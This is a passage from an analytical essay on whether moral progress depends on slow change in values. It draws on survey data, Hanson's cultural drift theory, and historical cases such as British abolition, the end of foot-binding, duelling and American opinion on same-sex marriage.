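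Comparing many cultures would reveal the tendency sooner. Averaged over sixteen independent cultures, the random part would be only about 0.06 after 500 years, less than the improvement of 0.1. But cultures are rarely independent, because they conquer, trade with and copy one another. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. If one empire imposes the same law on sixteen peoples, their shared law is closer to one piece of evidence than to sixteen.

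A participant in the discussion of *Whither Moral Progress?* suggested another possible test, which is to take moral judgements that changed early in history and count how often they flipped afterwards. A random walk should flip more often than a process with a direction. But random walks flip less often than most people expect. Suppose a society starts out neutral about some practice and moves one equal step at random towards approval or disapproval in each of 21 generations, or about 500 years. There is roughly a one in three chance that it never crosses from one side to the other. A single judgement that has lasted for centuries is therefore weak evidence of progress, though many independent ones would be stronger evidence.

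A commenter on Schwitzgebel's essay pointed out that values might also have momentum, so that a change in one direction becomes more likely to continue that way, even if the original direction was due to chance. Schwitzgebel agrees that this could make trends within a culture last for decades or centuries, and suggests that comparisons between cultures would be more informative.

Even a steady trend with few reversals need not be moral progress. The philosopher François Kammerer suggested to Schwitzgebel that history might be moving towards the dominance of capitalism. Voting rights could also spread because of a ratchet, as someone noted in the discussion of *value evolution*. Some party will often expect to gain from giving a group the vote, and taking it away again is usually harder. Schwitzgebel's test could therefore rule out aimless drift without showing that values have improved.

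If people in the past would approve of our values, and understood what they were approving, that would be evidence of progress rather than drift. If values had only drifted, ancient Romans should on average find ours as repellent as we find theirs, because the distance between two societies is the same in both directions. In the discussion of *value evolution*, one participant predicted otherwise. A modern visitor to Rome would be horrified by slavery and gladiators, but a Roman visitor to a modern city would mainly be surprised that people could feed and entertain themselves without either. On this view, Romans accepted slavery largely because they thought it necessary.

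Other participants disagreed. They expected a visitor from the past to be appalled by marriages between races and by women with authority over men. One compared such a visitor to people today who think that criminals deserve to suffer, many of whom would be appalled by a future society that treated criminals with kindness, even if it had little crime. If there is an asymmetry, it probably concerns the practices that people defended as necessary evils, not those they valued for their own sake. The evidence would have to come from what people in the past wrote about their own institutions, including whether they apologised for them.

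The records for most of history are also too poor for Schwitzgebel's survey, and gaps in them can mislead researchers, as they did in the retracted Seshat study of moralising gods.

Curry and colleagues found that people approved of helping kin and returning favours in every society for which the researchers had evidence. This counts against unlimited drift, because if every value drifted freely, some societies should by now have stopped approving of such behaviour. Perhaps societies that abandoned these values fell apart. That would explain why the values persist, but a value that people have always held isn't evidence that morality has improved.

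### Are the values of different countries converging?

Good evidence about ordinary people's values in many countries covers only the last few decades. The World Values Survey has run since 1981. In *World Value Drift*, Robin Hanson summarises an analysis of 40 of its questions, which 406,185 people in 76 countries answered between 1981 and 2022. Overall, the countries' values moved further apart.

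The differences between countries grew on 27 of the 40 questions, and grew most on emancipative values. The spread of national averages increased by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Between the first and latest surveys in each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

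The trend does not seem to come just from adding more varied countries to the survey. Among 33 countries with data from all three decades, values were more distinctive in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s. But distinctiveness did not clearly increase between the 2000s and the 2010s, so the divergence may have slowed.

If each country drifted independently, national values should spread apart, so this finding fits the Random Walk Theory better than simple convergence. Other data fit the theory less well. Countries in the same region became more alike, and countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the period. Support for emancipative values rose on average in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed about the same in Africa and Asia. Independent random steps would be unlikely to produce such regular patterns. Shared religion, imitation or growing wealth might produce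 them, but none of these necessarily makes values better.

Countries can also diverge while moving in the same direction. Average income was about $25,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong in 2000, and about $50,000 in both by 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. Pakistan's growing emphasis on obedience is harder to explain this way, because Australians came to emphasize it less.

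Forty years is a short time to look for convergence. If some societies adopt a new value before others, the differences between them will grow at first and shrink only when the others follow. In 1750, slavery was legal in most of the world. By 1850, Britain and Mexico had abolished it while Brazil and the southern United States defended it, so governments were further apart on slavery than they had been a century earlier. Today no government legally recognises it.

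## What caused the changes that look like progress?

Governments everywhere now outlaw slavery, but this supports slow change in values only if whatever led to abolition depended on being slow. Some processes are slow only because something delays them. A letter from London took weeks to reach New York in 1800, and its reader would have lost nothing if it had arrived the next day. Other processes work better because they take time. A jury that hears both sides takes longer than one that votes at once, but is less likely to make a mistake. Moral progress in general supports slow change only if its causes needed time in the way a jury does.

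### Did people slowly discover moral truths?

Michael Huemer thinks people gradually recognised the truth of liberal values, a view that gives time a larger role than the other main explanations do. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that the trend towards these values can't be a random walk, because changes on slavery, torture, war and votes for women all fit one coherent outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries, and have reached nearly every society. If each change had a separate explanation, such as slavery becoming unprofitable once economies became industrial, it would be a remarkable coincidence that people also turned against torture, conquest and dictatorship in the same few centuries.

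He argues that moral insight came gradually because hardly anyone can see far beyond the norms of their own society. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued against religious persecution but refused to tolerate atheists, because he thought no promise or oath could bind them. Once people accepted toleration for believers, later reformers could see that it should cover atheists too. Over several centuries, such small steps can take a society from horrific values to decent ones without anyone foreseeing the whole change.

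This limits how far values can move in each step, but not how soon the next step can follow. If more people were free to question a society's norms and could spread their arguments faster, that society might take the same steps in the same order within one lifetime. Huemer himself compares ethics to science, where long, difficult work alternates with revolutions in which opinion shifts quickly.

Robin Hanson doubts that people were learning moral truths at all. Like Sauer, he asks in *Testing Moral Progress* why so much of the learning came so late. He also finds it odd that countries familiar with one another's values still differ so much, since people can learn from foreigners. His third objection is that liberal values have risen steadily, whereas the beliefs of ideal learners would move unpredictably. Probability theory implies that a rational person can't expect new evidence to push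 their confidence in a particular direction. If British voters in 1850 could have foreseen that evidence would make them 90% sure that women should vote, they should have been 90% sure already.

Huemer could reply that the spread of printing and schooling explains the recent acceleration, and that prejudiced people are not ideal learners, so their beliefs can move in one direction for a long time as a prejudice weakens. The differences between countries are harder for him to explain, unless some societies started with stronger prejudices.

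Scott Alexander's dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* disputes the idea that agreement on a value is evidence that the value is correct. Important men in France, China and Nigeria wear ties, but nobody concludes that ties are objectively correct. Clothes have also become plainer almost everywhere since the time of Louis XIV, probably because ornate clothes stopped marking out the rich once other people could afford them. One character adds that a philosopher in 1750, looking back on three centuries of European conquest, could have used Huemer's method to argue that colonialism was right.

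The coincidence that impresses Huemer also looks smaller given how much these changes influenced one another. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster 2019) points out that the American campaigns for racial and sexual equality both appealed to rights, and that India's independence movement inspired many others. Governments negotiated the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights together at the United Nations, soon after a war many of them had fought in. If countries copied and pressured one another, their agreement is not the result of many independent discoveries. This weakens Huemer's case for moral realism, but some of the people others copied may still have had a genuine insight.

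### Wealth and security

Hanson prefers to explain the trend by rising wealth. Huemer objects that the oppressors in the past were usually rich. Hanson replies that a society's wealth can have different effects from an individual's. For example, rich people save more of their income than poor people in the same country, but rich countries don't save more than poor ones. People in rich countries also have far fewer children than people in poor countries, even though rich and poor people within a country have about the same number.

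Ronald Inglehart provided some of the best evidence, along with a theory that people who grow up poor or in danger tend to put economic and physical security first for the rest of their lives, while people who grow up safe care more about autonomy and self-expression. His *Changing Values among Western Publics* describes surveys of six West European countries in 1970. Among people aged 65 or older, "materialists", who prioritized security, outnumbered "post-materialists" twelve to one. Among people under 25, who were born after the Second World War, post-materialists were slightly more numerous.

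Inglehart followed the same generations for about 35 years, and the shift he had predicted in 1971 took place, which suggests that this gap did not arise only because people become more cautious as they age. The political scientist Christian Welzel likewise reports in *Why the Future Is Democratic* that emancipative values are rising in most places with survey data. However, in the surveys that *World Value Drift* summarises, the averages for Africa and Asia hardly moved.

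Change of this kind is slow because it happens as younger generations replace older ones. Suppose that everyone keeps the values of their youth and lives for sixty years as an adult. If all children start to grow up with new values, half of the adults will hold those values thirty years after the first of these children come of age, and all of them will after sixty. This can happen without anyone checking whether the new values are good. The theory also implies that a generation that grew up less secure than its parents should move back towards the older priorities.

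Wealth does not explain some cases well. Cotton planters were among the richest people in the United States, and they fought a war to keep slavery. Alexander's dialogue suggests that the explanation is temptation. White Southerners lived where cotton grew, so they had a strong motive to build a system of racist beliefs that justified the profits, while Northerners had little to lose by condemning slavery. One character expects people to start respecting animals soon after somebody invents a good substitute for meat. If that is right, people might wait centuries for a new technology without becoming any wiser, and then their values could improve within a few years of its arrival.

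Hanson returned to this theme in an October 2026 post, *Mistaking Context for Virtue*, asking readers to imagine giving a large group of elites from 1700 today's technology, wealth and economic options. If they would soon share many of our values, we owe those values partly to our circumstances and should take less credit for them.

### Fewer threats from outsiders

Buchanan and Powell attribute the growth of the moral circle to a decline in threats. As Cofnas summarises their theory in *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (2019), strangers could bring early humans disease, compete with them for food, attack them or undermine beliefs that held the group together. But strangers could also offer trade or mates. In their view, natural selection therefore left people able to develop more than one kind of morality. People care mainly about their own group when they see signs of danger,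 and become readier to include others when they live in safety and plenty.

Alexander's dialogue mentions that people in regions with more pathogens tend to have less liberal values. But these regions also tend to be poor, so it is hard to separate the effect of disease from the effect of poverty.

Cofnas objects that the theory can't explain why the treatment of women improved. Men oppressed women because women had less power and men could ignore what they wanted, not because men saw them as a dangerous group of outsiders. This seems right, and it means the theory covers only part of what people call moral progress. It works best for attitudes to foreigners and to religious and ethnic minorities.

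A morality that responds to danger can change quickly in either direction. Before the genocide of 1994, Rwandan propagandists told Hutu listeners that the Tutsi meant to dominate them again, and many people then helped to kill their neighbours. On this theory, a long period of gradual improvement does little to prevent a reversal once people become afraid.

The theory gives gradualists one argument. A reform so sudden that people feel endangered could make them less generous to outsiders, including those the reformers wanted to help. But this is a reason to avoid frightening people, rather than a reason to go slowly. A quick reform doesn't always frighten people, and opponents of a slow one may have decades to alarm them about what is coming.

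### Institutions that keep what people have learned

Children born today probably have much the same moral instincts as children born in 1500, and they have to learn from others that slavery is wrong. Hanno Sauer therefore gives institutions a central role in moral progress. Laws, courts and schools can preserve what earlier generations worked out, so people benefit without having to work it out again.

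Institutions can also improve conduct by working around people's weaknesses, which Sauer calls institutional bypassing. For example, before Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872, a tenant who voted against the landlord's candidate risked eviction. Secrecy let tenants vote as they wished without making landlords kinder or tenants braver.

This explanation comes closest to the jury. Judges who apply a law to hundreds of disputes can find faults that its authors missed, and a legislature can then correct them. But once one society has gone through this process, others can copy the result quickly. In February 1946, American officials took about a week to draft a constitution for occupied Japan that included equal rights for husbands and wives. They worked that fast partly by borrowing from constitutions that other countries had already tried. Japan adopted a revised version that year and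 has never amended it. Institutions can preserve injustice just as well, as the slave codes of the American colonies did for generations.

If institutions matter this much, gradualists may worry too much about values. In *Most Progress Not In Morals*, Hanson argues that societies gained much more from new kinds of institution than from better norms. He compares social norms to walking. People still need to walk, but most improvements in transport came from inventions such as boats and gondolas, and even walking improved mainly through better boots and pavements. He adds that norms suited to present conditions may not suit later ones, so we can't count them as lasting gains.

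This distinction is hard to apply to abolition. Parliament changed a legal institution, but under pressure from people who had come to think slavery was wrong. Without that change in opinion, the new law would have been much easier to evade.

### Arguments, campaigns and the role of philosophers

People sometimes change their values because somebody shows them they are being inconsistent. Hopster gives the example of a dog owner who eats meat from factory farms. A vegetarian friend asks how the farms differ from dog fighting, which the owner finds abhorrent. To be consistent, the owner has to find a relevant difference, condemn the farms or stop condemning dog fights. Consistency alone doesn't make people kinder, since the owner could become consistent by accepting more cruelty. But appeals to consistency help explain how campaigners could extend rights from one group to another without first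 persuading people of a new moral theory.

Philosophers seem to have had less effect than one might expect. Around 1785, Jeremy Bentham wrote a long defence of legalising sex between men but did not dare publish it. It first appeared in full in 1978, eleven years after Parliament began to legalise such relationships in England and Wales. Slavery also had critics long before abolitionism became a powerful movement. Hopster cites research by Nigel Pleasants, who argues that abolitionists succeeded only when wage labour offered a workable alternative. If so, slavery lasted as long as it did partly because people could not imagine managing without it, and not because they needed more time to judge it.

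One exception is Cesare Beccaria's *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), which attacked both torture and the death penalty and was soon famous across Europe. Tuscany abolished torture and the death penalty in 1786. But Beccaria had the advantage that a single ruler could put his advice into practice.

Hopster argues that the main actors were more often groups demanding what they were owed. Cofnas's own explanation centres on such demands. Most people dislike being abused for the benefit of the powerful, and they resist when they get the chance. In 1791, for example, enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began a revolt that ended slavery there within three years. Cofnas thinks foragers had kept would-be tyrants in check for the same reason. A ruler with an army is harder to overthrow than a bully in a band of a few dozen people, so progress in large states was slow.

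Self-interest can't be the whole explanation. Nearly 400,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, and few of them stood to gain from ending it. Cofnas attributes such cases to empathy, which he expects to grow as societies become less violent. But to the extent that he is right about resistance, powerful people caused much of the delay by defending their privileges, and that delay did not improve the result.

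### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

None of these explanations shows that moral change went well because it was slow. Hanson distrusts fast change in values for a different reason, one that does not assume that values have improved. He discussed it in The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 235 Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and has developed it in many posts since.

The theory starts from the idea that humans owe their success less to individual intelligence than to copying one another. When people copy those who seem successful, and groups with bad habits shrink or die out, useful customs can accumulate even if nobody understands why they work. For this to continue, according to a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a culture needs enough variety and selection relative to how fast its environment changes and its customs drift for internal reasons. Otherwise its customs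 will become less and less able to help the people who follow them survive and spread.

Hanson thinks technology and business still meet this condition. A fisherman can try a new net and count the catch, and others will copy it if it works. But people share norms about marriage, children or status with a whole community, so they can't easily vary them alone. Selection can test such a norm only if whole communities grow or decline because of it. Hanson believes four changes have made this test fail.

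| What matters | Centuries ago | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, dominated by one worldwide elite culture |
| Selection | Famine, disease and war often destroyed cultures | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates are the main pressure left |
| Change in the environment | Slow | The world economy doubles in less than twenty years |
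| Drift from within | Most people respected tradition and feared change | Activists win admiration by changing norms |

An example with invented numbers shows how these conditions interact. Suppose a norm works best at a certain setting. In each generation, selection removes a fifth of the norm's distance from that setting, and the norm then moves at random by about 0.1. The norm will typically be about 0.17 away from the best setting. If selection removes only a fiftieth of the distance, the norm will typically be 0.5 away, and if activists also make the random moves four times as large, it will typically be 2 away. A changing environment adds to this error. If the best setting moves by 0.02 per generation, the norm will trail it by 0.1 under the stronger selection and by 1 under the weaker.

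On these assumptions, smaller random changes would help, but slowness alone would not be enough. A society that froze its norms would avoid random errors but still fall further behind each generation as its environment changed. The theory therefore supports testing changes, and it supports slowing them only where the tests take a long time.

In *Beware Moral Fashion*, Hanson describes how norms might change without becoming more adaptive. People admire those who start a trend or join it early, whether or not the trend is an improvement. Such fashions are common where people disagree about what counts as better, as in clothes, music and politics. They are rare in screws, because engineers mostly agree on how to judge them. Discomfort and cost limit how far fashions in clothes can go, but Hanson sees no such limit on fashions in morals.

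He expects the results to be severe. Birth rates have fallen across most of the world, which he regards as the clearest sign that modern culture is maladaptive. He predicts that population will shrink, that innovation will nearly stop, and that insular groups with large families, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, will eventually replace today's dominant culture. In *Directed Culture Trials*, an October 2026 post, he warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways other than mass death and fragmentation to drive adaptation.

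This theory supports caution about changing values, but a gradualist can't simply add it to the argument from moral progress. The changes that people most often call progress happened mostly in the last two or three centuries, when, according to Hanson, selection was failing. If those changes were drift, they are not evidence that slow change produces good values. If they were real progress, it came from fast and poorly tested change, and we have less reason to fear more change of that kind.

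### Would adaptive values be better values?

Adaptive norms may be terrible. Cofnas describes how hierarchical and warlike farming societies exterminated or absorbed the egalitarian foragers they met. The farming societies were well adapted, and many held slaves. A norm that denied girls an education might also spread if it led to larger families. We therefore can't use Hanson's theory to identify which changes were moral improvements. We could use it only to predict which ones would last, and a reformer might reasonably prefer a just society that lasted a century to serfdom that lasted a thousand years.

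It is also unclear by whose values drift is a loss. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish replace liberal Westerners, selection will be working as it should. Only people who value what would disappear, such as tolerance and scientific curiosity, would see a loss. Hanson replied in the comments that this is the point, and that just as Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its fall, we should want to prevent the fall of ours. He added that the collapse of a culture as widespread as ours would probably do great damage everywhere.

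That answer gives liberals a reason to care, but if they saved their culture by making it more like that of the Amish, they might lose what they wanted to save. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* notes a circularity here, since the wish to protect cherished values from selection is part of what Hanson blames for the problem. Hanson accepts that people would have to compromise. In *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), he suggests that large states could commit themselves to a sacred goal that they could not reach if civilisation collapsed, and use betting markets to help choose policies.

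Hanson's evidence for drift is mixed. A reader of *Beware Moral Fashion* objected that morals seem to be moving in one direction, roughly towards utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever most increases everyone's wellbeing. Some of Hanson's own work supports this objection. For *Staying Like Foragers*, he used three AI language models to find 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to classify each change as a move towards the habits of foragers, who valued equality and group discussion, or towards those of farmers. Of the changes they could classify, the share towards foragers rose from 37% between 1400 and 1726 to 59% and 65% in the next two periods, and 89% in the last hundred years.

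The models both selected and judged the changes, so these figures may partly reflect the opinions of modern writers. But if nearly nine in ten changes really went the same way, values did not follow a random walk over the last century. Hanson explains the trend by arguing that when selection weakened, rich and safe people returned to ways of life that humans had always been naturally inclined towards. If so, the change was predictable, but not necessarily adaptive or morally good.

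The claim that variety has collapsed is also hard to reconcile with Hanson's own *World Value Drift*, which found growing differences between countries, the largest of them on the emancipative values that he thinks a global elite has spread. He could answer that elites have converged while ordinary people have not, and that even very different nations offer far less variety than hundreds of thousands of villages did. The prediction about innovation is weaker still, because it relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who wrote that its results "are not a forecast".

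People can also learn whether a norm works without waiting for a culture to die. A government considering whether to abolish the death penalty can look at murder rates in countries that have already done so. Hanson would say that such comparisons detect quick and local effects but miss those that take centuries to appear, which is a fair concern about norms for marriage and childbearing. But to learn about effects that appear within a few decades, people mainly need countries to change at different times so that they can be compared. Each country could still change quickly.

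## Were the great moral improvements slow?

Even a sudden change looks gradual when averaged over enough centuries. Suppose a country accepts a cruel custom for 480 years and then turns against it completely in the next 20. Opposition to the custom rises by an average of 0.2 percentage points a year over the whole 500 years, but all of that rise happens in the last 20, at 5 points a year.

Averaging over places can mislead in the same way. If a country has fifty districts of equal size, and a new one starts abandoning the custom each year and finishes within five years, the national figures will show a steady change of about two percentage points a year for half a century. Yet the people in every district will have lived through a fast change.

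Dating a change from the final vote or ban makes it look faster, because it leaves out the campaign. The table below therefore separates the preparation, when most people carry on as before, from the turn, when most of the change in law, conduct or opinion takes place.

| Change | Preparation | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| End of the British slave trade | 1787–1805 | 1806–1807 |
| End of slavery in most British colonies | 1823–1832 | 1833–1838 |
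| End of slavery in Saint-Domingue (Haiti) | Escapes and revolts throughout the colonial period | 1791–1794 |
| End of foot-binding in one rural Chinese district | 1874–1899 | 1899–1919 |
| End of duelling in England | Early 1600s to 1820s | About 1830–1852 |
| American support for same-sex marriage | 1970–1996 | 1996–2022 |

### The British campaign against slavery

Quakers had attacked slavery since the seventeenth century, but Britain had no national campaign until 1787, when a group in London founded a society to abolish the slave trade. Support then grew very quickly. Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade in 1792, according to the National Library of Scotland. The House of Commons voted that year to end the trade gradually. In the notes to *The Breakthrough 1787–92*, the historian Seymour Drescher mentions that carpenters in Liverpool, the main slaving port, discussed pulling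 down abolitionists' houses if the trade ended.

New Internationalist's *Anti-slavery pioneers* (2007) recounts that the House of Lords blocked the bill and abolition took another fifteen years. War with revolutionary France, which began in 1793, also made popular campaigns look dangerous to the government. Parliament finally banned part of the trade in 1806 and the rest in 1807. A mass movement had therefore formed in about five years, well before the law changed. Someone who looks only at the twenty years between the first campaign and the final Act could mistake this obstruction for a gradual change in values.

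A national campaign against slavery itself began only in 1823, and many of its supporters were cautious. Huzzey's *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning* describes a Plymouth meeting that year that petitioned for "the gradual abolition of Slavery". The town's campaigners then concentrated on asking Parliament to make slavery less harsh. Elsewhere, demands for immediate abolition grew, and well over a million people signed petitions in 1833. Parliament passed an abolition act that year, but it made most former slaves work for their old masters as "apprentices" until 1838.

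The two campaigns together took 51 years, longer than many enslaved people lived. But English ships had been carrying enslaved Africans since 1562, so Britain dismantled the system in much less time than it had taken to build. Jones (1998), in *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*, finds bursts of petitioning with "periods of reversal and decay" between them.

### The Haitian Revolution

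The half a million enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, the richest French colony in the Caribbean, began their revolt in August 1791, before any parliament had acted to free them. Two years later, a French commissioner who needed soldiers against Spain and Britain proclaimed freedom in the north of the colony. In February 1794, the revolutionary government in Paris abolished slavery in all French colonies.

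Napoleon reversed the abolition of slavery in 1802. In Guadeloupe, French troops forced people back into slavery, which lasted until 1848. In Saint-Domingue, the former slaves defeated the French army and founded Haiti in 1804. The same sudden reform lasted in Saint-Domingue but failed in Guadeloupe, and the main difference was that the former slaves in Saint-Domingue had the stronger army.

A gradualist could say, largely correctly, that this was a change in power and not in values, since the slaves had always wanted freedom and most planters never accepted it. But then the freeing of about four million people in the southern United States would not count as a change in values either, because most slaveholders there gave way only after losing a war. If we count only changes in which the oppressors were persuaded, we leave out much of the record of abolition on which the case for moral progress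 depends.

### Foot-binding

For about a thousand years, Chinese families bound the feet of young girls so tightly that the bones often broke. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) traces the custom from palace dancers in the tenth or eleventh century to the upper classes and then to most of the population. By 1835 it affected 50 to 80% of women, depending on the area. The emperor tried to abolish it in 1665 and failed, and another edict failed in 1847. Chinese scholars condemned it throughout the nineteenth century, with no apparent effect.

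Mackie compares footbinding to the side of the road on which people drive. Sweden had to move all its traffic from the left to the right at once in 1967, because anyone who changed sides alone would have caused a crash. Chinese parents believed that a girl with natural feet could not marry well, so no family wanted to be the only one to stop, even if it hated the practice.

In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Larger societies followed in the 1890s, and one grew to 300,000 members. These societies also taught people that binding was harmful and that the rest of the world did not practice it.

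An example with invented numbers shows how pledges and education could work together. Let *x* be the share of families that have given up binding. A family that binds gets a benefit of 2*x*, because bound feet stand out more as they become rarer. A family that doesn't bind gets 12*x* − 4, because its daughters need other families willing to accept them. When everyone binds, each family gets 0, and one that stops alone gets about −4. If a third of families stop together, they each get 0, the same as before. Once more than 40% have stopped, every family does better by not binding, so the rest stop too.

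Now suppose campaigners convince people that binding is harmful, which lowers the value of binding by 1 and raises the value of natural feet by 1. The tipping point falls from 40% to 20%. If a third of families have already pledged, the whole district will abandon binding.

Mackie's best evidence comes from Dingxian, a conservative rural area about 125 miles south of Beijing. The share of girls with bound feet there fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. Chinese women who opposed foot-binding in the 1890s had thought that it "could only be given up by degrees", but they were wrong about Dingxian. Parents' control over marriage declined much more slowly. In a survey of Chinese cities, parents had arranged 54% of marriages made between 1900 and 1938, 31% of those in the late 1940s, 20% in the early 1950s and 1% around 1980.

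The custom lasted longer in many other villages. Bossen and Gates report in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* that it survived rebellions, famines and the fall of the empire, and continued into the 1920s and 1930s. They think parents bound girls' feet to keep the girls sitting at work, spinning and weaving. According to CNN (2017), their interviews with about 1,800 elderly women suggest that binding declined in each area only when cheap factory-made cloth arrived.

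*Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) analysed interviews with about 7,500 women born before 1943, 57% of whom had their feet bound at some point. Girls who had heard of the government's ban were as likely to have bound feet as those who had not. Earlier research it cites found that binding made no significant difference to most women's marriages, but that women still believed it did even as the custom ended. This is a problem for Mackie's theory, which implies that parents stopped binding because they no longer thought their daughters' marriages depended on it.

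The economic explanation has problems too. In *How moral progress happens*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rosehadshar (2022) points out that two analyses of largely the same interviews disagree about Sichuan province. In one, girls who did craft work for sale were 2.5 times as likely to have bound feet, and in the other only 1.05 times. The essay concludes that the campaign probably ended foot-binding years or decades sooner in the cities but made little difference in the countryside.

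Whichever explanation is right, most Han Chinese families still bound their daughters' feet in 1900, and hardly any did in 1950. Even on the slowest plausible account, the decline took about fifty years, after footbinding had spread for centuries.

### Duelling

English critics of duelling had made most of their arguments by 1614, when Francis Bacon, then attorney general, prosecuted men for arranging a duel. The law treated killing in a duel as murder, but juries seldom convicted gentlemen who had fought fairly. Two serving prime ministers fought duels, William Pitt in 1798 and the Duke of Wellington in 1829. But the last fatal duel in England, between two Frenchmen, took place in 1852.

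Kwame Anthony Appiah uses duelling as an example of a moral revolution, and Klenk and colleagues quote his remark that such changes happened with "astonishing speed". He argues that good arguments were not enough to end duelling, and that gentlemen gave it up because their idea of honour changed. Sending a challenge now lost a man the respect he might once have lost by refusing one. Duels had remained common among officers and politicians until shortly before the custom ended, despite two centuries of criticism, so it did not fade gradually. The change was slower to reach some other countries, and French and German officers went on duelling until the First World War.

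### American opinion on same-sex marriage

Opinion polls let us follow one recent change, in American views of same-sex marriage, almost year by year. A gay couple in Minnesota sued for the right to marry in 1970 and lost. In 1996, 27% of Americans thought same-sex marriage should be legal. Support passed 50% in the early 2010s, the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, and support reached 71% in 2022. Support rose 44 points in those 26 years, an average of 1.7 points a year.

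Young people replacing old ones can explain only part of this. In 2021, about 60% of Americans over 65 supported same-sex marriage. They were all at least 40 in 1996, when fewer than a third of people over 30 supported it. Many adults must have changed their minds, which is evidence against Inglehart's view that people mostly keep the values of their youth.

Gallup's *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S.* (2024) found 69% support and reported that the long rise had stopped. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) report that support had fallen to 65% by May 2026. Most of the fall was among Republicans, 37% of whom were in favour, according to The Journal's *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows*. The 2026 poll reached 1,001 adults (FOX 7 Austin, *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows*, 2026), so its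 result could be off by about four points. But two earlier polls in a row had found 71%, so the decline is probably real. It has undone about a seventh of the rise since 1996.

Gradualists might take the decline as a sign that people hadn't had enough time to make up their minds. If they were right, we would expect support to fall in both parties. A fall mostly among Republicans suggests the issue has become more closely tied to party loyalty, which could also happen to a value that spread slowly.

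### Why norms can turn suddenly

The economist Timur Kuran argues that people often hide their real opinions for fear of disapproval or punishment, a practice he calls preference falsification. A norm can then look secure long after most people have privately rejected it. In 1989, for example, communist governments in Eastern Europe fell faster than even many of their opponents expected.

Suppose a hundred people all secretly dislike a custom. One will criticise it publicly whatever the others do. Two more will speak up once two people have, a fourth once three have, a fifth once four have, and so on. Only the first person speaks, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. Now suppose one of those two becomes slightly braver and will speak after hearing only one critic. That makes two speakers, so the third person joins in, then the fourth, and soon all hundred are speaking. The share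 of people who criticise the custom publicly has risen from 1% to 100%, although nobody's opinion of it has changed.

People can also follow a custom that most of them openly reject. Mackie cites a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, in which 60% of the women and 58% of the men wanted to abolish female genital cutting. Yet 66% of the women and half the men intended to have it done to their own daughters.

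Researchers have produced sudden changes in norms in laboratory experiments. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, the economists Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler gradually changed participants' preferences while rewarding them for conforming, to test theories of when a group would switch to a new norm. In *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a VoxEU column about the study, they point out that it is hard to know whether a society's norms still reflect what its members think.

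*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how large a committed minority has to be to change a convention. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, and each partner suggested a name for a person in a photograph. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who had been told to keep using a different one.

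In the five groups where this minority made up 21% or less, the attempt failed, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it made up 25 to 31%, most of the others switched, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of groups, one extra person made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal threshold. Their participants had no reason to care which name won, whereas a slaveholder stood to lose a fortune from abolition. A group that can call on police or soldiers may also defeat a committed minority much larger than a quarter. The experiment does show that a convention can look stable when it is close to collapse. It also shows that a new convention needn't be better than the old one to win, since one name for a photograph is as good as another.

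Given these mechanisms, gradualists could reply that people's private values changed slowly and only the public norm changed fast. That is probably true in some cases. But if people have already rejected a custom in private, slowing the public change would only make them pretend to accept it for longer.

### What counts as a moral revolution?

Scholars of moral revolutions disagree about whether they have to be fast, and about other questions that affect what we can learn from such cases. The philosopher Dan Lowe offers a definition that is comparatively easy to apply. He says a moral revolution has occurred when a substantial majority of a society accepts a general moral belief that a substantial majority used to reject. If two thirds counts as substantial, the change in American opinion on same-sex marriage would have qualified in 2022, when 71% were in favour, because about 68% were opposed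 in 1996. It would fall just short in 2026, with 65% in favour.

Robert Baker requires a deeper change, in which people come to condemn what they used to accept, or accept what they used to condemn, and judge by new concepts and criteria. He models this on Thomas Kuhn's theory of scientific revolutions, in which scientists replace a whole framework after it runs into problems it can't solve. Critics of an earlier version of the comparison objected in 1978 that morality has no clear counterpart to a scientific framework or to the findings that overturn one. Pleasants answers that ordinary people's moral practice can serve as the framework.

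If Baker is right, people on either side of a revolution may have trouble understanding each other. Kitcher likewise thinks that a revolutionary change may be impossible to justify by the standards people started with. This would make it harder to show that people before the change would have approved of it, however slowly it came. But foot-binding doesn't seem to fit this account, since Chinese parents knew that it hurt their daughters, and many thought it useless long before they stopped.

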